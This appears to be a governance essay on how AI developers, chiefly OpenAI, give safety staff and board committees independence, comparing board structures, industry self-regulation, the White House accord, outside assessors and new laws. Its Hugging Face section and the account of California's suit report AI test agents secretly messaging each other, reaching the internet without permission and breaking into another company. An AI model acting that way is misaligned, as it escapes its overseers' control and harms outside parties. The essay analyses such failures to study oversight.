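Kolter told O'Brien in late 2025 that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. He wouldn't say whether it had ever held up a release, because its proceedings were confidential. In May 2026 he had to answer under oath, in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript, in which Kolter testified that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more data before a final review had caused delays on many other occasions. He said nobody had pushed back.

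Kolter's account is the best public evidence that directors can slow down a frontier model without provoking a crisis like that of November 2023. Its main weakness is that he didn't describe the models or say how long the delays lasted, and a delay of three days would mean much less than one of three months. It is also unclear why managers didn't resist. They may have respected the committee's authority, or the committee may have asked only for delays that managers could easily accept.

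Informal delays may matter more than formal ones. In the launch case, the directors can't tell whether the head of safety or the engineers are right about the attack on industrial control software. A committee with an approval right doesn't have to know, because it can decline to finish its review until the safety team has repeated the attack 400 times. That gives the chief executive a strong reason to find the chips for those tests. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group has no such power.

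### The Hugging Face breach

Two months after Kolter testified, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. The dates in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Not For Private Gain show how little of the warning reached people who could have acted on it.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What people at OpenAI knew |
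|---|---|---|
| Late May | agents left messages for each other and reached the internet without permission | one internal team had noticed |
| 27 June | responders linked suspicious activity to the test | they advised that stopping it "was not required" |
| 5 to 8 July | after an outage, staff rebuilt the damaged server and restarted the tests | the leaders of the response didn't know about the message board |
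| 10 to 13 July | agents found passwords for Hugging Face and broke in | nobody had noticed |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack | nobody had connected it with OpenAI |
| 20 July | staff connected the attack with OpenAI's agents | OpenAI told Hugging Face and went public by the next day |

OpenAI (2026) said that the SSC would oversee its review of the incident. It is not public whether the committee had heard about any of the earlier warnings. A warning that had not reached the leaders of the response in early July probably did not reach part-time directors by another route.

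Not For Private Gain argues that the breach was foreseeable and raises the question of whether the company's directors considered only the mission. The breach alone can't answer that question. People can miss a warning because they are rushing or saving money, which would be relevant to the question, but also because two teams don't talk to each other. California has since sued OpenAI over its testing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), so a court may obtain the records.

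The breach also resembles BP's problem with the remit of its independent expert. The model mainly responsible was for internal use only, so the committee had no release to halt. The memorandum does let the committee oversee how OpenAI develops and deploys models and require safeguards, so it could have insisted on monitoring during the tests. But it would first have had to find out that OpenAI's automated monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, weren't running.

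A director needs no technical training to ask which tests run without monitors, but it is hard to know in May that this is the question to ask when several hundred others would sound equally sensible.

OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot". It promised more isolated test environments and much more computing capacity for monitoring, and said it was still reviewing the practices that had shaped its response.

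### Overlapping boards and a second outsider

When OpenAI restructured, every director of the Foundation except Kolter also joined the company's board. OpenAI's *Our structure* says this avoids "fragmented governance" and lets the mission and commercial success advance together. This argument has some merit, because directors who sit only on a charity's board may hear about the business late, as Toner says happened in 2023. Conflict between two boards could also leave managers without a clear answer on an urgent safety question.

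The overlap nevertheless weakens most of the Foundation's powers over the company. The Foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors, but nearly everyone who would vote on a removal is also a company director. If the company refuses to lend staff to the committee, the Foundation's board makes the final decision, and the same people would be on both sides of the dispute. Not For Private Gain's *November update* adds that the Foundation has the sole right to appoint the company's directors but not the sole right to remove them. A director who annoyed investors could therefore lose the seat without the Foundation's agreement, although the Foundation would choose the successor.

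The company's own board decides which of its members are independent. Altman is the only director who works for the company, so a majority is independent under a narrow definition. Critics want a broader definition because some directors have business ties to OpenAI. When David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY, joined both boards in July 2026, the OpenAI Foundation introduced them as experienced leaders of global institutions. Not For Private Gain points out that both companies are customers large enough for OpenAI to feature on its website. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a page by critics of the restructuring, lists other ties. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, also runs Sierra, a business partner of OpenAI, and the director Adam D'Angelo owns shares in Cerebras, a chip company with which OpenAI signed a contract worth about $20 billion.

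The memorandum also required a second director, besides Kolter, to serve only on the Foundation's board by late October 2026. On 9 September OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, who also joined the SSC and is a non-voting observer on the company's board. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, helped develop the standard method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, and later worked on testing models for the US government. The OpenAI Foundation said its governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions".

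His appointment appears to meet the requirement. Delaware had asked for at least two directors who were not on the company's board, and there are now two. California's text differs slightly, saying that one "current" director would serve only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI had said in 2025 that a second director would "transition" to that position, which suggests that an existing member would give up a company seat. Nobody seems to have done so. The *OpenAI Report Card*, written by critics of the company, accepts that OpenAI met the minimum but counts only two non-overlapping directors out of 11. With Vélez and Vince, the number who sit on both boards has grown since the restructuring.

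The same may be true of the committee. If the three members who served with Kolter in 2025 are still on it, company board members hold three of its five seats.

Christiano is clearly an expert. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at roughly 4% within a year and 15% within three. He describes these numbers as his beliefs, not the output of a model. He doesn't think OpenAI or the rest of the industry is on course to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and he writes that outsiders should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

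Because of his appointment, he must now stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all model evaluations at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he remains an adviser. So few people are qualified for both jobs that the government can no longer use one of its best evaluators for the work he knew best.

OpenAI must also publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission. Not For Private Gain expected the first report around October 2026 and wanted it to explain how the SSC had learned of safety incidents, what it had done about them and what staff it had. No report appears to have come out by the end of November. The memorandum sets no date, so OpenAI could argue that it still has until the end of the year.

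### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust takes no part in most decisions about models but helps choose the directors who oversee them. The trustees own no shares in the company. Under the plan Anthropic published in 2023, they would elect a growing number of directors and eventually a majority. Those directors sit on the company's only board, so the trust avoids OpenAI's problem of the same people sitting on two boards, one of which supervises the other.

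The company's charter also gives the directors a somewhat clearer purpose by committing the company to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" (quoted in Lévesque, 2026, *Public Good or Private Gain?*).

The trust's weakness is that its trustees usually learn of the chief executive's decisions on risk only afterwards. In the launch case, the trustees could respond to a bad decision by electing a different director the following year, while OpenAI's committee could hold the model back that week.

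Shareholders may also be able to change the trust. Under the 2023 design, a large enough supermajority could alter the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic has since raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). If that provision survived the listing, a supermajority is probably harder to assemble among thousands of shareholders than among a few dozen venture investors. The new shareholders may also be less patient with delays.

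The two companies draw on the same small group of experts. Christiano was one of the trust's first trustees and left in 2024 to work for the government.

### What directors can learn without staff

The members of the SSC have other jobs. Kolter, for example, runs a university department. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to support its oversight of the company, although it had hired people to make grants. At the Musk trial, Taylor said that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". That may be a fair description of who does the research, but it oddly leaves out the Foundation's role in checking it.

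Part-time directors have little time to review each model, as a rough calculation shows. If five directors each give the committee 100 hours a year, it has 500 hours in all. With a major model every 110 days, that leaves about 150 hours per model, or 30 hours per director, including meetings. The agents in the Hugging Face breach exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. At one minute each, reading them would take almost 1,200 hours, which is more than two years of the whole committee's time.

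Directors therefore see what someone else has selected. Much of this selection is innocent, because a manager who has to reduce a month of test results to four pages must leave nearly everything out. Kolter receives everything that the company shares with its board, which guards against managers telling the two boards different things but does not help when no manager has passed a warning to either board.

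Directors can also talk to the researchers directly and learn what to ask. In their letter to the committee, Korbak and colleagues write that before OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, he had talked with board members about his work on keeping models monitorable. If the dismissals have made other researchers afraid to speak, as the letter claims, the committee may now hear less than it did in the summer, and it would have no way to measure the difference.

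A small permanent staff would help more than another expert director. The committee could appoint several engineers who can read test logs, an investigator and a lawyer, and only the committee could dismiss them. The memorandum lets the Foundation borrow company employees free of charge, but they would later return to the company, so they would have the same worries about pay and promotion as Boeing's delegated engineers. The Foundation can easily afford its own staff. Ten people at $1 million each would cost $10 million a year, or 1% of the $1 billion the Foundation said in March 2026 that it would spend over the following year.

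The staff would need raw information as well as board papers. For instance, a rule could require the company to notify them within a day whenever a model reached the internet without permission. Under that rule, they would have received a notice in late May 2026, about six weeks before the agents attacked Hugging Face. They might still have misjudged it, because it could have been one of dozens. One OpenAI employee said that related incidents had "been happening for a while". But the staff would have had time to ask whether the agents were also talking to each other, and a team inside the company already knew the answer.

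Management could reasonably object that this creates a second safety function that would repeat the first one's work and give more people access to secrets. The company's own safety team might also become less careful if it expected the committee's staff to catch its mistakes, as bank managers may have become after their banks appointed chief risk officers. Both problems are smaller if the committee's staff don't routinely test models. They could follow up incidents, compare the board papers with the underlying results, and pick one or two tests before each release for an outside evaluator to repeat.

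## Whether internal independence can hold without a regulator

A board committee with its own engineers, a protected head of safety or a reserved block of chips lasts only until someone with the power to abolish it decides to. In nuclear power, medicines, banking and aviation, a public authority makes such arrangements hard to abolish. No comparable authority oversees American AI companies, so their arrangements depend on promises, reputation and the courts.

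### The sceptical argument

The case against relying on internal independence has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Whoever grants independence to safety staff can withdraw it.
2. Competition rewards a company for withdrawing it, because independent safety staff cause delays.
3. Outsiders can't see the withdrawal in time to object.
4. Internal independence therefore fails when it is most needed, which is when a dangerous model is also a very valuable one.

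Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who left OpenAI's board after Sam Altman's return, came to a similar view. In May 2024, they wrote in *The Economist* that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They thought that if any company could have governed itself safely, it would have been OpenAI, and they called on governments to regulate. Their experience was of one crisis, in which they were on the losing side, so it can't show that every company would fail in the same way.

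### Charters, contracts and irrevocable money

A company can withdraw a policy by publishing a new one, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause. A charter or a contract is harder to change. But the shareholders who vote on a charter also lose money from delays, and a contract helps only if the other party is willing to sue.

Google DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating with Google for a more independent legal structure, partly because they did not want a single company to control very powerful AI. As the laboratory's owner, Google could refuse, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that it had ended the talks.

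Facebook, now Meta, went further in 2019, when it put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund an Oversight Board that can reverse its decisions about individual posts. But in January 2025 Meta rewrote its rules on hateful content and announced the end of its American fact-checking programme. The Oversight Board later said that Meta had announced the changes hastily and departed from its regular procedure. The board still had its money and its power over individual posts, but Meta had bypassed it in making the year's most important decision.

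The first premise is therefore too strong, because a company can make independence difficult to withdraw by giving someone else money or a right that a court will enforce. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has its approval right under a contract between two organisations with mostly the same directors, so neither is likely to sue the other. The attorneys general behind the 2025 memorandum are more credible enforcers. Even a company with no regulator needs some outside authority to make its promises credible.

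### Competitors, insurers and staff

The second premise fits the launch case, where a month's delay could lose customers to a competitor. Rivalry can also push companies to promise more oversight. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Altman matched the promise for OpenAI, but that was easy to do, and OpenAI's terms two months later were much narrower.

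Reputation is a weaker restraint than it looks because AI companies share it. If one causes a disaster, the public may blame all of them, so each company benefits when the others are careful, even if it takes no care itself.

Insurers could in principle reward companies for protecting their safety staff. American nuclear operators insure their plants through a mutual company that requires them to belong to the industry's safety institute and uses the institute's ratings in setting premiums. That insurer pays when a reactor is damaged, so it has a reason to look for bad management. Most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people outside the company, and an insurer would have a reason to prevent it only to the extent that courts made the developer pay. In late 2025, several large insurers asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business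 policies, which would remove their reason to inspect policyholders for those risks.

Staff can exert more pressure, because good AI researchers are hard to replace. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew it. But the largest staff revolt at an AI company, at OpenAI in November 2023, restored the chief executive the board had dismissed. Employees with valuable shares may support the head of safety in some disputes but favour going ahead with a launch in others.

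### How much outsiders can see

Outsiders can compare successive versions of a company's safety framework and see when the company has dropped a promise. They have much more trouble seeing a shrinking team or a shortened memo. The public learned that OpenAI's Superalignment team was short of compute only as the team was closing.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), participating AI developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then approved what non-public information METR could disclose. METR could therefore see some problems that the companies' customers and shareholders could not, but it needed permission to describe them in any detail.

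The third premise is true of most of what happens to a safety function from day to day. It is less true of public events such as a resignation or dismissal. Outsiders hear about these, but by then the company has already lost the person they would want to protect.

### Why a regulator needs honest insiders

Opponents of regulation can reply that a regulator would have the same problem. Its inspectors would know less about a new model than the people who built it, and would see it later. The FAA had legal authority over the 737 MAX but did not learn what some of Boeing's engineers knew. If safety staff are too frightened to record a bad result, inspectors won't find it in the company's files.

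Regulators are also slow. The European Union's duties for general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025, but the authorities could not enforce them until a year later. A company could release several major models in that time.

Governments can also withdraw protection. The American bank regulator that proposed to exempt most banks from its stricter risk rules acted within its powers. A safety officer protected only by such a rule could lose that protection after an election.

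These are good reasons not to replace internal independence with inspection, but they don't show that internal independence is enough without a regulator. A regulator also changes what insiders are willing to do. An engineer is more likely to record a bad result if an inspector may ask for it, and a manager is less likely to tell her to delete it. Other industries offer some evidence on how much difference this makes.

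### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984, a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Jennifer Nash observes in her study of trade associations that environmental codes have emerged in industries the public considers untrustworthy or inherently unsafe. The Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted its own code, Responsible Care, in October 1989.

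Every member of the association had to take part. The programme's six codes contained more than 100 practices on subjects such as pollution, accidents and communication with neighbours. Companies had to set targets and employ certain specialists, but the codes did not specify how much pollution to eliminate. Each year, the chief executive signed the company's assessment of its own progress, and no outsider had to verify it. One of the association's directors described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it expelled none for this in the programme's first decade.

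King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the Responsible Care programme reduced pollution. They used the toxic emissions reports that American factories must submit to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), taking those from 3,606 chemical facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. The number of firms in the programme rose from 130 to 160 over the period, and they owned about a third of the facilities.

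King and Lenox weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by how harmful they are, giving more weight to chemicals for which a smaller spill triggers an emergency report. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for rubbing alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect from a facility of its size in the same branch of the industry, and measured how each firm's results changed from year to year.

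King and Lenox found no evidence that the chemical industry's Responsible Care program made its members improve faster, and members seem to have improved more slowly than other firms. Firms that polluted more than expected had also been more likely to join. King and Lenox suggest that membership could make the worst companies harder for outsiders to identify, since every member displays the same commitment, and so reduce the pressure on those companies to change.

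Firms chose whether to join, so members may have differed from other firms in ways the data did not capture. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this with a longer dataset and reached a harsher result, that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. Routine emissions are also weak evidence of whether the programme prevented rare disasters like Bhopal, which are the closer parallel to an AI catastrophe.

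By October 2002, the industry had strengthened the programme by replacing the old codes with a new management system and adding a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King argues in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that successful programmes tend to have impartial checks on compliance, a forum where members can revise the rules, and pressure from campaigners or a threat of regulation.

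### Self-policing with and without inspectors

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied self-regulation where a regulator is present. From 1993 to 2003, they followed American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. Some had promised the EPA to look for, report and correct their own violations, usually in return for lower penalties. Short and Toffel asked which of these facilities then complied better with the law.

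Facilities that promised to police themselves were more likely to do so if regulators were closely watching them and their competitors. They were also more likely to follow through if they had promised without an explicit threat of punishment. A company that makes the promise only to escape a penalty may lose interest once the threat has passed. Regular inspections give a willing company a continuing reason to do the work.

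Companies with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through, so self-policing worked worst where the public most needed it, much as the sceptical argument predicts. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation is useful but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

Regulators don't inspect at random, and managers who volunteer to report violations may already care more about compliance, so the study can't prove that inspections caused the difference. Clean air rules are also much more precise than any rule about a frontier model, since inspectors can measure chimney emissions but not yet the chance that a model will help someone attack a power station.

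### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The best-known success of self-regulation comes from American nuclear power. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the companies that ran nuclear plants feared that one more accident at any plant could close every plant. By the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how it worked.

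INPO sends teams of experienced staff, many on loan from other operators, to spend about two weeks at a plant watching people work. It then rates the plant and presents its findings to the company's senior managers. The ratings are confidential, but INPO has disclosed them to chief executives at an annual meeting. An executive whose plant came last had to face peers whose businesses it endangered, several of whom knew enough about reactors to ask difficult questions.

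Peer pressure did not always work. INPO criticised the management of Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, for years with little effect. In March 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the company a damning assessment of its leadership, and the chairman and president soon left. Rees's account suggests that peer pressure worked partly because everyone knew the NRC could intervene.

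INPO can also call on the regulator. King and Lenox report that, by the time of their study, INPO had twice shared its assessment of a plant with the NRC, and one of the NRC inspections that followed led to a shutdown. Responsible Care's managers had no comparable threat against a company that ignored them.

AI companies would find INPO hard to copy. Most American electricity companies in the 1980s had a monopoly in their own area, so an engineer from Ohio could study a plant in Georgia without learning anything that would win customers. OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar products to the same customers, and an inspector on loan from one would learn the other's plans. Independent specialists could replace borrowed engineers, but the companies would then have much less direct knowledge of which competitor was careless.

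### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the closest thing to an American industry code for frontier AI. President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page document on 29 September 2026. It describes four layers of control.

- Technical controls monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during training and use. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that gain access to computer systems in unintended ways.
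- An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company corrects any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports of both and ensures that the company acts on them.

This is close to the three lines model with a board committee above it. But nothing in the accord prevents a chief executive from dismissing the head of the internal team, cutting its budget or rewriting its reports before they reach the directors. A company could put the team under the executive responsible for launches and still claim to have followed the accord.

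Trump called the accord "morally binding". The National Law Review points out that the accord carries no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance. It also doesn't define an independent auditor, require companies to publish the audits or specify what directors must do about a serious finding. One sentence near the end says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, who are to report on the opportunities and risks of AI within 120 days, around the start of February 2027. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts this light approach with Trump's June order, which set up a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release.

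The companies have since agreed to deadlines. After they met officials on 3 December, the White House said they would form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the January deadline, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadlines make failure easier to notice, but so far the only consequence of missing them would be embarrassment.

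The accord meets King's three conditions better than the early version of Responsible Care did. It calls for outside checks, and the companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. It is weakest on the threat of regulation, because the government that would have to carry out that threat has described the accord as a way for companies to police themselves.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

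OpenAI's agreements of 16 November with four outside organisations give an early idea of how companies may interpret the accord. OpenAI said in a post, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, that the organisations' assessments supported its commitments under the accord. The assessors can see some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, such as unreleased models, source code and training data, but each has a limited assignment.

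| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | six people for four months, with restrictions on whom they may interview |
| METR | misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | one training run, with a second assessment still to be agreed |
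| Transluce | the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | six weeks, and no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | the internal workings of models during training | a report mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo, whose terms are the most detailed, will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a removal affects its conclusions. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, thezvi reports, so readers will at least know that OpenAI declined to answer.

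The rules on interviews are much stricter. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, the assessors must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the assessor's team.

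The critics mainly complain that Altman had promised "employee-like access". METR said in October that outside experts should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assignment is narrower than the one METR proposed. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October argue that the arrangement would make it easy for the company to hide whatever it wanted.

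OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen them. It also said assessors may ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Companies have legitimate secrets, and the four organisations will probably learn things about OpenAI's models that no outsider has known. METR had only six days on site when it investigated the Hugging Face breach, so Apollo's four months is a large improvement.

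The subject of the assessments matters more than their length for the independence of OpenAI's safety staff. thezvi points out that none of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policy. An assessor could find that the company's monitors work well and never learn that executives had overruled the people who run them. Transluce's planned second assessment, in early 2027, should come closer to checking this, because it will include information on how test results influence release decisions.

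### What the law requires

Several laws now require companies to describe or organise their internal governance, and unlike the accord, they carry penalties.

| Rule | Dates | Duties on internal governance | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, commitment 8 | published July 2025, with the AI Act's related duties enforceable since August 2026 | assign and resource responsibility for serious risks, and promote a healthy risk culture | the EU's AI Office can fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover under the act |
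| California's SB 53 | in force since January 2026 | publish and follow a safety framework that includes governance practices, and give staff an anonymous reporting channel | the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | in force from January 2027 | publish and follow a similar framework | the attorney general can seek up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

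Commitment 8 comes closest to requiring independence. Under the code, one sign of a healthy risk culture is that the staff who assess risks have enough independence and the right incentives to judge them without bias. Companies should also let staff challenge decisions about risk, and tell them every year how the company protects whistleblowers. But the code is voluntary. Meta refused to sign it and has to show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act.

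SB 53 mostly requires companies to follow the frameworks they write for themselves. A large developer must explain how its internal governance ensures that it carries out its framework, but the law doesn't specify how independent the safety staff should be. Meta's framework, under which the risk director depends on the executive who approves the launch, could satisfy this requirement as long as Meta follows it. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, since a vague framework is harder to violate. But a company that materially weakens its framework must publish the new version and its justification within 30 days.

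The law requires a large developer to send its officers and directors a summary of reports from the anonymous channel at least once a quarter, although the developer does not have to send an officer accused of wrongdoing the report about them. An engineer's warning can therefore reach the board without the chief executive's approval.

New York's law repeats much of California's but requires companies to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days. Illinois, by contrast, has a law on outside audits of frontier developers. A legally required audit is harder for a company to cancel than a voluntary one, but the result still depends on who chooses the auditor and what the auditor may see.

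The size of the penalties matters as much as the duties. Suppose a company with $40 billion in annual revenue would lose $300 million by delaying a launch for a month. A $1 million fine is too small to affect the decision, even if the company is certain to pay it. The maximum European fine would be $1.2 billion, but if the company sees only a 10% chance of paying it, the expected cost is $120 million, and launching on time still looks cheaper than delaying. A court order to stop would be more effective than either fine.

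### California's suit against OpenAI

California asked for such an order on 16 November, the same day OpenAI announced its assessors. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about them. It attributes the Hugging Face breach to a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety, and alleges that the company did not follow its internal policies. OpenAI had allegedly admitted to the attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These self-reported incidents were not necessarily cyberattacks.

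The state also alleges that OpenAI obstructed its investigation. The company reportedly answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is accurate, even a prosecutor with subpoena power had trouble finding out what happened inside the company, which supports the sceptics' third premise. A judge can order OpenAI to produce more, but that takes time.

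OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that since the breach the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general's office (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court appears to have ruled on the allegations by early December.

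The suit relies on California's older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance (conduct that harms a whole community). Under the unfair competition law, a company's misleading public statements about its safeguards can be grounds for a suit. The state wants OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from unlawful conduct and pay $2,500 per violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a judge counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalty would be only $400,000. Counting every customer who read a misleading statement would produce a far larger sum. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more to the safety staff than the money.

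### Inspectors, courts and hired auditors

People who say that AI companies need outside oversight may mean a regulator that inspects them, a court that enforces their promises or an auditor the companies hire. Each would help a head of safety in a different way.

| | Regulator that inspects | Court that enforces promises | Auditor the company hires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the process | the regulator | someone who knows of a broken promise and has the right to sue | the company |
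| What it can see | whatever the law lets inspectors demand | records the judge orders the company to produce | whatever the contract allows |
| When it usually acts | before or after harm | after harm | while the company is developing the model |
| What it can do | impose penalties or, with enough authority, stop a release | award damages or order changes | report its findings, and publish them if the contract permits |
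| Most likely failure | inspectors don't understand the model | the decision comes too late | the company narrows the contract or doesn't renew it |

In the launch case, an inspector could demand the results of the test on industrial control software and ask why the chief executive wanted to go ahead. Under a duty like the one in British licence condition 13, the regulator would receive his reasons without having to ask. The regulator would still need staff who could judge whether the engineers were right to call the result a fluke.

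A court is unlikely to help within three weeks unless someone already has strong evidence that the launch would be unlawful. But the chief executive may behave differently if he expects a judge to read the head of safety's memo two years later. A court can also make the company honour her employment contract or a rule in its charter, while an auditor can only report a breach.

An auditor already working on site could examine the test the same afternoon, but that speed helps little if the contract covers a different model or if the auditor must inform the company before talking to the person who found the problem. The company also decides whether to invite the same auditor back.

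A company can reduce these weaknesses without waiting for a new law. It could hire an auditor for four years, let the auditor interview any employee in private, and have the auditor review the safety function's budget, staffing and overruled advice. Signing the contract would be voluntary, but if the company ended it early, the contract could require the auditor to send the reasons to the state attorney general. The head of safety could then call the auditor on the day of the bad result without having to tell the chief executive.
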